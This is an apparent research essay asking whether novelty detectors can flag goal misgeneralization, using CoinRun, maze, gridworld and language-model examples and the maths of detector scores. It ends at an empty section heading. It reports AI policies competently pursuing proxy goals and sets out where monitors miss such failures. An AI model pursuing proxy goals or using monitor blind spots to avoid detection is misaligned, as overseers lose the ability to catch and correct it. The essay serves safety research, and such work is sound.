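# Can novelty detectors catch goal misgeneralization on familiar-looking inputs?

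## The failure and the proposed alarm

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers have proposed guarding against it with novelty detectors, programs that compare each new input with the system's training data and raise an alarm when the input looks too different. They reason that systems go wrong mostly in situations unlike those they trained in. The proposal works only if the inputs on which a system pursues the wrong goal also look unusual enough to trigger the alarm.

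### CoinRun

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional platform game in which a character starts at the left edge of a level and runs and jumps past obstacles towards a coin. Software generates the levels, so each one has its own layout. According to the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, a level ends if the character touches lava or a monster, or after 1,000 time steps, and the coin is the only source of reward.

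Researchers usually train a program to play such a game with reinforcement learning, a method that improves behaviour by trial and error. The program learns a policy, which is a function (here a neural network) that takes in the current screen image and gives a probability for each possible move. After each move the game returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The training distribution is the set of levels that the generator produces during training, together with how often each kind appears. If later levels differ systematically from these, there has been a distribution shift, and researchers call the new levels out-of-distribution (OOD).

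In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained policies on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the policies on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The policies still avoided the monsters and cleared the gaps, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

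Two goals fit the training record equally well. The intended goal was to get the coin, and the proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earned the same reward in training, was to move right. The rewards matched because a character that reached the right end always got the coin. Langosco and colleagues also checked that the policy was heading right and not just heading for the end wall. They made the wall permeable, and the character went straight through and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

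The policy may not ignore the coin completely. Even a policy that did would sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such a policy would miss it. Their trained policy missed the coin less often than that, which suggests a weak pull towards it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible. In both experiments, the coin's position had little influence on where the character went.

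Langosco and colleagues found that, in this game, randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the policy's pursuit of the coin, and more randomization helped further. They trained a series of policies, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin, and counted how often each policy missed the coin and reached the end of a test level. They also counted how often the character died or got stuck on training levels, so that they would not mistake a less capable policy for one that better pursued the coin. Similarly, Shah and colleagues found that policies trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

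The 2% figure does not carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ran comparable tests in three small maze games, mixing in a controlled share of levels where the intended and proxy goals require different behaviour. In one game, 1% of such levels was enough for ordinary training to produce the intended goal, but the other two needed around 10%.

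They also explain why training can fail when only a small share of levels separates the goals. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and that share is α. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere does perfectly on the remaining levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training only gets within some margin ε of the best possible return. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy-seeking policy falls within that margin, and training may settle on it. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

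### Two definitions, and a different kind of failure

"Competently pursuing the wrong goal" needs a criterion, since almost any behaviour looks purposeful to a generous observer. Langosco and colleagues borrow one from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others on telling agents from devices. An agent acts so as to reach some goal. A device just follows a fixed rule from observation to action, with no goal behind it. Given a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did in a level, one can ask how probable τ would be if an agent had produced it, averaging over many possible goals, and how probable it would be if a device had produced it, averaging over many possible rules. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories,

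$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

They tested the criterion by computing both probabilities for scripted paths on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that took the shortest route to the goal's former location, comparing the two gave a 0.9999 probability that an agent had made them. For paths that wandered at random unless they happened upon a memorized route, that probability was 0.07. So the criterion separates the clear cases. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down. For CoinRun, they rely on watching what the policy does.

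Shah and colleagues give a definition that adds a condition and also applies outside reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a small amount of further tuning would make it do the task well there. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if the behaviour already achieves that goal without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally.

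The added condition matters in borderline cases. A policy might head purposefully to the wrong place in a new environment, but have been unable to reach the right place even with some retraining. Under the agent-versus-device test, it misgeneralizes its goal. Shah and colleagues would call that a capability failure, because the policy lacked the means to do what its designers wanted. They regard their notion of capability as provisional, and "a small amount of tuning" is open to interpretation. CoinRun is a fairly clear case, because reaching a coin halfway along a level takes the same running and jumping that the policy already displays.

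A capability failure looks different from goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a three-dimensional world. It learned to do this by following a partner that knows the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead swapped the partner for one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the wrong partner and collected repeated penalties. Its skill made the outcome worse, since getting stuck or acting at random would usually have earned a total of 0 or 1.

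In the slides that accompany their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure in CoinRun itself by changing the contrast of the agent's view. Flipping an image or changing its contrast alters the whole picture, whereas moving a coin leaves nearly all of it unchanged. An alarm that responds to strange-looking images could therefore work very well on the usual demonstrations of capability failure, but that would tell us little about how well it would work on a policy with the wrong goal.

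### How a novelty alarm works

The proposal to use such an alarm has wide support. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization and lists anomaly monitoring among the potentially promising directions for dealing with misaligned systems. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, built an alarm for CoinRun. When the situation looks unfamiliar, the agent hands the next move to a supervisor. The results were mixed. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, propose such an alarm for large language models. In their design, a novelty detector works alongside a guard model, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe conversations, and an alarm from either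 is enough to block a response or send it to the developer for review.

These systems share four steps.

1. **Fit.** The designers give the detector the training data, or a sample of it, and it builds a summary of what normal inputs look like. It normally sees no examples of misbehaviour, because the whole point is to catch failures that nobody anticipated.
2. **Score.** For each new input the detector computes a novelty score, a number that is higher the more the input departs from that summary. The score may measure a distance from the training examples or an improbability under a fitted statistical model. It may use the raw input, such as the pixels of a frame, or the activations inside the policy's own network.
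3. **Threshold.** The designers choose a cut-off. Trinh and colleagues take percentiles of the scores that the training data themselves receive. With the cut-off at the 95th percentile, one training frame in twenty would set off the alarm.
4. **Alarm.** If a new input scores above the cut-off, something else takes over: a supervisor, a refusal, a safe stop.

No step in this list involves a goal, the reward or what the policy is about to do. A detector that uses the policy's activations depends on the policy, but it compares those activations only with activations from training inputs.

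Setting the threshold means trading false alarms against missed harmful cases. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, and recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Suppose a detector scores nine frames from a game. In five, the policy is doing what its designers want, and the scores are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. In the other four, it is pursuing the proxy goal, and the scores are 4, 6, 7 and 10.

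| Alarm if the score exceeds | Harmless frames flagged | False positive rate | Harmful frames flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 5.5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 3.5 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Researchers often compare detectors without committing to a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The nine frames form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful frame scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. A perfect detector reaches 1, and a coin toss gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the harmful cases tend to look more ordinary than the harmless ones.

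An alarm can have a good AUROC and still be useless, because AUROC gives weight to thresholds that would be unacceptable in practice. A CoinRun level can last 1,000 frames, so a false positive rate of 1% per frame would interrupt a full-length run about ten times. Feng and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceed it, and report recall at that threshold.

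These measures can also mislead because much of the research on novelty detection counts an input as a positive case if it comes from outside the training distribution, whether or not the system handles it well. A high AUROC in such a study means that the detector separates new data from old. It doesn't measure how well the detector separates harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour, which matters here because goal misgeneralization is a failure of behaviour.

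### Novel is not the same as bad

An input may look familiar or novel, and the system may behave well or badly on it. An input is "familiar-looking" here if a given detector assigns it a low novelty score. It need not be identical to anything in the training data, and a different detector may give it a high score.

| | The policy behaves well | The policy behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar-looking input (low score)** | No alarm, correctly | No alarm: the failure goes through |
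| **Novel-looking input (high score)** | False alarm | Alarm, correctly |

The definition has to refer to a detector because the boundary of "the training distribution" is hard to draw. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that only the training examples are indisputably in the distribution, and every other input requires some generalization. They illustrate this with ordinary photographs at increasing brightness. At the second of four levels, the classifier's accuracy has fallen from about 94% to about 80%. If those photographs count as out-of-distribution, a perfect detector will reject four right answers for every wrong one. The same difficulty arises in CoinRun, whose generator makes a new layout every time. A useful detector has to treat a new arrangement of platforms as familiar and a coin in the wrong place as novel.

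False alarms are a manageable nuisance. Feng and colleagues test for them with harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which are unusual relative to their training data. They note that developers can add such cases to the training data, after which the detector should stop reacting to them. Until then, false alarms waste some supervision and reduce usefulness somewhat.

Failures on familiar-looking inputs are the serious problem, and better novelty detection does not necessarily remove them. Guérin and colleagues showed this by simulating a perfect detector. They tested two image classifiers on 27 collections of out-of-distribution images, used the known labels to reject every out-of-distribution image and accept every other one, and counted how many of the classifiers' mistakes this caught. The median share caught was below 93% even in the most favourable case, where the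 out-of-distribution images showed kinds of object that the classifier had never learned. It was lower for blurred or brightened images and for images that an attacker had subtly altered. The missed mistakes were all on ordinary images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, who work on systems that help aircraft find the runway, draw on this result in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) when they describe novelty as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. They treat detecting novel inputs and detecting inputs that a model will get wrong as separate tasks.

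These mistakes are wrong labels from image classifiers, not wrong goals, but the same gap can occur with policies. The maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how. Suppose ordinary training on a game needs about 10% of levels to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal, but only 5% do. The policy may well learn the proxy goal and misbehave on levels inside the training distribution. The designers fit the detector to the same training data, which includes those levels. If they set the threshold so that 1% of training levels exceed it, the detector can flag at most 20% of the levels on which the policy goes wrong, even if every alarm is correct. The same limit applies on average to new levels of the same kind, and a better novelty score cannot raise it at that threshold.

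The original CoinRun is an easier case for the detector. In every training level the coin was at the far right, so a coin in the middle of a level is new, and a detector that responded to it could in principle raise the alarm before the character runs past. To do so, it would have to score a frame with a misplaced coin higher than nearly all frames from unseen but harmless levels, which have their own new platforms, monsters and backgrounds.

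## What changes in the input when the goals separate

If a fixed policy gets much less reward in use than it did in training, the situations it meets must differ from those in training, and a short calculation gives the minimum size of that difference. The calculation doesn't show where in the input the difference lies. In the known cases of goal misgeneralization, it may be an object in a new place, such as a moved coin, which is visible in the first frame, or a pattern that takes many steps to emerge.

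### Why something must change

Take a policy whose network no longer changes. Its return R(τ), the total reward along a trajectory τ, lies between 0 and some maximum G. Let P be the probability distribution of its trajectories in training and Q the distribution in use. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any one event A:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_\tau |P(\tau)-Q(\tau)|.$$

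The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no trajectory in common. The average return can fall by at most G times this distance:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[R]-\mathbb{E}_Q[R]\;\le\; G\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

This holds because the left side is the sum of (P(τ) − Q(τ))·R(τ) over all trajectories. Trajectories more common in use than in training contribute zero or less, so leaving them out cannot lower the sum. In the remaining terms, R(τ) is at most G, and the differences P(τ) − Q(τ) add up to TV(P,Q). Researchers call bounds of this kind simulation lemmas. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) has one for trajectory distributions, and a proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the same fact about averages.

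In CoinRun the coin is worth 10, so G = 10. Suppose a policy averages 9.5 in training and 3.5 in use. The gap is 6, so the distance is at least 0.6. This means some event must be at least 60 percentage points more or less likely in use than in training. That event could be the coin appearing somewhere other than the far right.

The bound works in only one direction, because two distributions can be as far apart as possible without any loss of reward. For instance, even with the coin in its usual place, new CoinRun levels are at a distance close to 1 from the training levels used by Langosco and colleagues, yet the trained policy still navigates them.

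The difference can also be spread thinly over time. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a version of the lemma for single steps. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly below 1. The change in value is then at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

times the average total variation distance between the old and new probabilities of the next state. For γ = 0.99 this factor is 19,800, while the return cannot exceed 100. An average shift of about half a percentage point per step is enough for the bound to allow a complete loss. That is a worst case, but it means that a shift too faint to notice at any single step does not guarantee good performance over a whole episode.

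### Familiar situations at new frequencies

The failure rate can rise even if nothing in use is new. Let P(x) and Q(x) now be the probabilities of a situation x in training and in use, and suppose that no situation is more than w times as common in use as in training. Let F be the set of situations in which the policy fails. Adding up over F gives

$$Q(F)=\sum_{x\in F}Q(x)\;\le\; w\sum_{x\in F}P(x)=w\,P(F).$$

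So the failure rate rises by at most a factor of w. If a policy fails in 0.1% of training situations and w = 100, it may fail in as many as 10% of situations in use, and every one of those failures can happen on an input that also occurred in training. This worst case arises when the situations where the policy fails become 100 times more common. A training set of 100,000 levels would have contained about 100 situations where the policy fails, possibly too few for training to correct it.

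This is a frequency shift. An unseen input, by contrast, has probability zero in training, so no finite w covers it and the bound gives no guarantee.

The distinction depends on what counts as a situation. Nearly every generated level is new if we compare levels pixel by pixel. The bound becomes useful once we group levels into kinds, such as "coin at the end" and "coin elsewhere", and assume that the policy's failure rate on each kind is the same in training and in use. A detector would need a similar grouping to flag when a rare kind had become common, and its designers would have to know which feature to group by.

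Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the shift behind goal misgeneralization as a rise in the share of distinguishing levels, those on which the intended and proxy goals require different behaviour. The share is α in the training distribution and β in the distribution in use. If the relative frequencies of levels within each kind stay the same, w is β/α.

They tested their policies only on levels from a generator of distinguishing levels, so β was about 1. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Even when the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of training levels, ordinary training produced a policy that headed for the corner. Here w is about 100, and the policy failed on a kind of level that had appeared throughout its training. When α is zero, as in the original coin experiment, the same failure occurs on a kind of level absent from training.

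Raising α is also a remedy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training methods that favour levels with high regret, where the policy falls far short of the best possible return. These methods usually increased the share of distinguishing levels during training. In the cheese game, all of them produced the intended goal at an α of 1%, where ordinary training had failed.

### Information missing from the input

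Both bounds assume that the situation or trajectory includes everything the reward depends on, but a detector often receives less than that. In a game with two identical doors, for example, the prize might always be behind the left door in training and the right door in use, with the screen going dark as soon as the character opens either one. A policy that always picks the left door would drop from full reward to none. The frames would be the same in both settings, so no detector that reads only the frames could tell the settings apart. The complete trajectories include the prize's position, so none occurs in both settings.

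Designers can also hide information by accident. Procgen, the suite of games with generated levels that includes CoinRun and a maze game, draws each frame at 512 × 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 × 64 before the policy receives it. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked at 100 random maze levels after this shrinking. A line-shaped goal object had vanished in about half of them, and a gem in about 20%. Objects that remained visible covered one to four coloured pixels, at most about 0.1% of the frame. A detector that received the same small frames would lack the same information as the policy, while one that received the full-size frames might not.

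### A familiar object in a new place

Langosco and colleagues used one of these mazes for an experiment that closely resembles CoinRun. In Maze I, the policy controls a mouse and earns reward by reaching cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more policies with the cheese at random spots within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the policies got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

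In Maze I, the statistic that changed is the position of one object, the cheese, within a single frame. The policy has no memory and receives one frame at a time, so that frame contained the information it needed to find the cheese, provided the cheese was still visible after the frame was shrunk.

When the goals separate, the input changes little compared with the harmless variation between levels. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the observation is a 15-by-15 grid with a separate layer of yes-or-no entries for each type of content. Moving the cheese switches one entry off and another on. A new maze, which the policy handles without trouble, rearranges the walls across the whole grid.

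Another of their games has a piece of cheese and a dish. In most training levels the two are in the same place, and the policy may learn to go to the dish. When they are apart, their positions relative to each other have changed, but the frame contains no unfamiliar object. A detector that checked for each object separately would not flag the frame.

### New combinations of colour and shape

In Maze II, Langosco and colleagues removed location as a cue by rewarding the policy for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze. In the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The policy went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the route to the gem led through the line). This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines, though nothing in training showed whether colour or shape was supposed to matter.

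In training, the goal was always both yellow and line-shaped, but in the test each feature appeared without the other. The frame also contained a red object, a gem shape and a second object, none of which had occurred as a goal in training. The input therefore changes much more than in Maze I, provided that the objects are visible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak because half the time the policy could not have seen the red line.

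The researchers repeated the experiment in 5-by-5 mazes where both objects were always visible. They trained 100 policies that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the sequence of levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the line was green instead of red, many chose the line.

An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that each policy had learned to find its goal mainly through one channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. A policy that relied on green would go to a green line, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it was following shape. In a version with black backgrounds, policies' preferences between red and green lines explained just over half of the variation in their preferences between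 the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

The result is a problem for detectors that score only the frame. Two policies trained by the same procedure can receive the same test frame, and one will go to the line while the other goes to the gem. An input-space detector, which scores the raw pixels, gives that frame the same score in both cases, even though only one of the policies is pursuing the wrong goal.

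The preference for colour is not a general rule either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 policies in 8-by-8 mazes to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, some on one goal and others on two goals in succession. They then offered each policy every possible pair from a set of 24 objects. Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, and the choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of a policy's choices, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the policy would choose more often.

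These 108 policies had trained with only one object at a time, so the second object made every test frame new in at least one respect. An alarm triggered by that object would have gone off whether or not the policy went to the object it had trained on. Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first stage of training survived a second stage with a different goal. Fitting a detector only to data from the second stage would therefore leave out some of the training that shaped the policy.

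### Counts outside the usual range

In Keys and Chests, a policy collects keys in a maze and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. When keys were scarce, collecting every key was a good strategy because each one led to a reward. In the test, the policy made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Occasionally it got stuck trying to reach the inventory keys displayed in a corner of the screen. The failure is often milder than in CoinRun because collecting extra keys mainly wastes time, but the average return was still much lower than in training.

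Here the ratio of keys to chests changes. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary levels start with 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels start with 10 keys and 3 chests. Both kinds of level therefore start with thirteen objects of the same two types. But three keys can open only three chests, so an ordinary level always has at least seven chests left, while a distinguishing one never has more than three. A detector that counted chests could therefore tell any ordinary frame from any distinguishing one. A detector that measured overall similarity between images might not, because the maze and the position of every object also change from level to level.

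Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model, with no reinforcement learning involved. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. The model performed well on expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it asked a redundant question before answering, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2. This behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question, which had fitted all ten examples. The prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, so the intended behaviour was not hard to infer.

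The examples always had two unknowns, so zero, one and three are all new. Only zero caused this failure. A detector that measured distance from two would score zero highest, and a threshold between 1 and 2 would separate it from one and three. That is partly luck, since four unknowns would get the same score as zero even though the proxy goal gives no reason to expect the model to misbehave there.

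Whether an input looks novel also depends on the data the detector compares it with. A sum without letters is unusual compared with the ten examples, but very ordinary compared with Gopher's original training text, which almost certainly included many simple sums.

### Rare states that become common

Shah and colleagues produced a frequency shift in Monster Gridworld just by letting a game run longer. On a 14-by-14 grid, an agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point each time one of the monsters chasing it attacks. Shields earn no points, but a monster that hits a shielded agent disappears along with the shield. The grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

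The researchers trained one policy on 25-step episodes and tested it on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so a policy that always favoured shields would have done well in training. Later in the longer episodes, the policy has often destroyed every monster, and shields are no longer useful. This policy kept collecting them anyway, so it collected fewer apples. It did respond to the change, collecting somewhat fewer shields than a policy that always preferred them would have. A policy trained on 100-step episodes, which had encountered more situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

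Whether the test contained unseen inputs depends on whether we count whole trajectories or single frames. No training episode was 200 steps long, so every test episode was new as a whole trajectory. But frames without monsters were probably rare in training rather than absent. Training lasted at least 3 billion steps, so even if only one frame in a thousand had no monsters, the agent would have seen about 3 million such frames.

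The rate bound applies to frames as well. Suppose that 2% of training frames contained no monsters, that 60% of frames do in the longer episodes, and that the policy wrongly goes for shields in half of such frames. Then w = 30, and the share of frames with this error rises from 1% to 30% without a single new kind of frame. (If the policy has a memory, the situation also has to include whatever it remembers.)

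Another of their games, Tree Gridworld, has no separate test phase. The policy earns a point for each tree it chops down and keeps learning indefinitely, so its training data are everything it has experienced so far. The bounds above assume a fixed policy and apply only to a snapshot of this process. New trees grow back faster when more trees are standing. On a grid that holds at most ten, the formula that Shah and colleagues give works out as follows:

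| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree at each step |
|---|---|
| 9 | 29% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.0001% |

At first the policy moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the forest thinned out. In most copies of the game it then chopped down the last tree, and a new one takes a million steps on average to appear. The reward stayed near zero for a long time before the policy learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. In a variant where nothing grows on an empty grid, the reward did not recover.

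Until reward first peaked, chopping faster had always been an improvement, so the policy's experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" equally well. The number of trees then fell to levels that had been rare, because the policy had become better at chopping. This complicates the detector's first step, which is to fit a summary of normal inputs. A detector fitted to the early period, when the grid had ten trees, might flag a thinned forest. If the designers kept updating it along with the policy, each slightly thinner forest would resemble the ones just before it, and the detector could keep adapting without flagging the decline, even when only one tree was left.

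### A partner that leads the wrong way

In the task with coloured spheres, the policy kept following its partner even when the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) built the agent and describe the task's rules in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. Those rules make the change hard to spot. In each episode the software places the spheres at random and picks a correct circular order, which also counts in reverse. The agent gets +1 for entering the next sphere in that order and −1 for entering a wrong one. It isn't given the order, so it has to find it by trial and error or by watching its partner. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order is correct only one time in twelve.

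Suppose the correct order is 1-2-3-4-5. A partner that visits 1-3-5-2-4 makes a wrong move every time after the first sphere, but it still completes a circuit of all five. Since the correct order changes from episode to episode, 1-3-5-2-4 would be correct in some other episode. To an observer who doesn't know the order, a misleading partner on this circuit looks much like a helpful one. The agent's main sensor reports the type and distance of nearby objects, and the colour of the spheres. The agent can't tell from these readings whether the partner is on the correct route.

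The agent does, however, receive its own past rewards. Shah and colleagues, who ran the test with the misleading partner, point out that in principle it could easily have noticed that it was visiting the wrong spheres. It must have visited many wrong spheres before it learned to follow, so single penalties were familiar, but a history of repeated penalties while following a partner was new. Bhoopchand and colleagues note that the agent had met only near-perfect partners in training. In their own tests, a partner demonstrated a wrong route, and the agent repeated it even after the partner was gone.

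Bhoopchand and colleagues also added random noise to a helpful partner's movements, which the agent had never encountered in training. The agent could still work out and remember the correct route until the noise exceeded 30%, and at 50% it could still succeed by following the partner. A detector sensitive to odd movements would have flagged these harmless cases and could have missed a misleading partner that moved smoothly.

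### How visible each change would be

The cases below run from the most to the least visible change for a detector that scores one observation at a time. This order comes from reasoning about what each observation contains, not from measurements. Trinh and colleagues tested their alarm on CoinRun, but researchers have not tested detectors on most of these cases, and a different detector could easily change the order of neighbouring cases.

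| | Case | What a single observation reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze II | New colours and shapes, and two objects instead of one |
| 2 | Keys and Chests | Many keys and few chests |
| 3 | Expressions with no unknowns | No letters in the expression, where every example had two |
| 4 | Maze I | Familiar cheese in an unfamiliar place |
| 5 | Tree Gridworld | Fewer trees than usual, after a gradual decline |
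| 6 | Monster Gridworld | No monsters, which was rare in training but did happen |
| 7 | Misleading partner | At most one penalty |

The change in Maze II is the easiest to detect if the objects are still visible after the frame is shrunk. If they aren't, Maze II ranks last, because there is nothing left to detect. Keys and Chests ranks above Maze I because the ratio of keys to chests changes, which affects several objects at once, whereas in Maze I one small object has moved. CoinRun ranks beside Maze I, but its view follows the character, so the misplaced coin isn't in every frame.

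The expressions are hard to rank. The missing letters are a large part of a very short text, which is a reason to rank them high, but only if the detector compares the text with the ten examples in the prompt. In Tree Gridworld, timing matters as much as visibility. An empty grid is easy to recognize, but by then it is too late to prevent the damage, so a useful alarm would have to go off while a few trees were still standing.

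The last two would rank higher if the detector could look at more than one observation. A running count of frames without monsters would soon exceed any count from a 25-step episode, even though no single frame was new. After a few spheres, a record of the agent's rewards and its partner's movements would show that the partner was misleading. Both methods require the designers to choose in advance which quantity to track and over how many steps.

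## Novelty scores on the raw input

An input-space detector reduces a whole observation to a single number, and a small but important change can have little effect on that number. The common scores are the distance to the nearest training example, a kernel density estimate, the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and the likelihood under a deep generative model, all of which can be computed without access to the policy.

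### Distance to the nearest training frame

The simplest score treats a frame as a list of numbers. A 64-by-64 colour frame has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. The detector stores the training frames x₁, …, xₙ and scores a new frame x by its distance to the closest one:

$$s(x)=\min_i \lVert x-x_i\rVert,\qquad \lVert x-x_i\rVert^2=\sum_{j}(x_j-x_{ij})^2.$$

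An exact copy of a training frame scores zero. Some versions use the distance to a more distant neighbor, such as the tenth-closest frame, so that one odd training frame can't make a strange input look familiar.

This score is weak because it counts every value equally. If a coin covers 5 by 5 pixels, moving it changes 25 pixels where it was and 25 where it is now, or 150 values at three values each. If each value changes by 0.5, the squared distance is 150 × 0.5² = 37.5. If the coin stays in place and the whole background gets lighter by 0.1, the squared distance is 12,288 × 0.1² ≈ 123, so the harmless frame scores as much more novel than the one with the moved coin. The coin's size and both changes are illustrative, but the imbalance doesn't depend on the exact figures. A background change of about 0.055 would be enough to match the coin, and raising the ground by one pixel across the width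 of the frame, again with changes of 0.5, would give 48.

When the coin's usual place is off screen, as it often is in CoinRun, only the 75 values at the new place change, and the squared distance is about 19.

An extra 37.5 is hard to detect because harmless differences between game frames affect many values together, as when a background gets lighter or a platform moves. A background change of 0.05 gives a squared distance of 31, and one of 0.15 gives 276. The number of values alone wouldn't hide the extra 37.5. If harmless frames differed from the stored ones only by independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their squared distances would cluster around 123, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and the extra 37.5 would stand out clearly. Larger frames don't help, since they enlarge the coin and the background in the same proportion.

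Le Lan and Dinh (2020) note in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the distance between raw inputs rarely reflects how much they differ in meaning. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary a lot, but researchers more often apply it to a network's internal features than to raw inputs.

### Kernel density

A kernel density estimate places a small bump of probability around each training example and adds up the bumps:

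$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right).$$

Here d is the number of values in an input, K is the shape of the bump, often a Gaussian, and h sets its width. The novelty score is −log p̂(x), so an input far from all the bumps scores high.

Scoring the raw input for novelty can work well when observations are short. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested it on LunarLander, a game in which a policy lands a spacecraft using eight readings such as position, speed and tilt. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, then introduced nine kinds of fault partway through new runs. Kernel density had an AUROC of 0.997 when the readings jumped to a new range, but averaged 0.730 over all nine faults. One of the hard faults was a delay, in which each reading came from up to ten steps earlier. Mittag and colleagues point out that a density score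 can't detect this, because every delayed reading is an ordinary one. The best detector for that fault, which predicted each state from the previous state and action, reached only 0.697.

With 12,288 values, the sum of bumps behaves much like a nearest-neighbour distance. If the bumps are Gaussian and h = 1, a training frame at a squared distance of 37.5 contributes about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as much as one at 123. The closest frame therefore dominates the sum, and the score is roughly its squared distance divided by 2h², plus a constant. A wider bump evens out the contributions, but a lighter background still raises the score more than a moved coin does.

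Tests of detectors in reinforcement learning also tend to use changes unlike a moved coin. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) distinguish sensory anomalies, which distort what the agent observes (dirt on a camera lens), from semantic ones, which change how the environment responds to its actions (altered gravity). A moved coin fits neither definition, because it changes only the level's starting arrangement. The frame still shows the level accurately, and the rules of the game are the same. A detector could therefore do well on both kinds of anomaly and still miss a moved coin.

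### Reconstruction error

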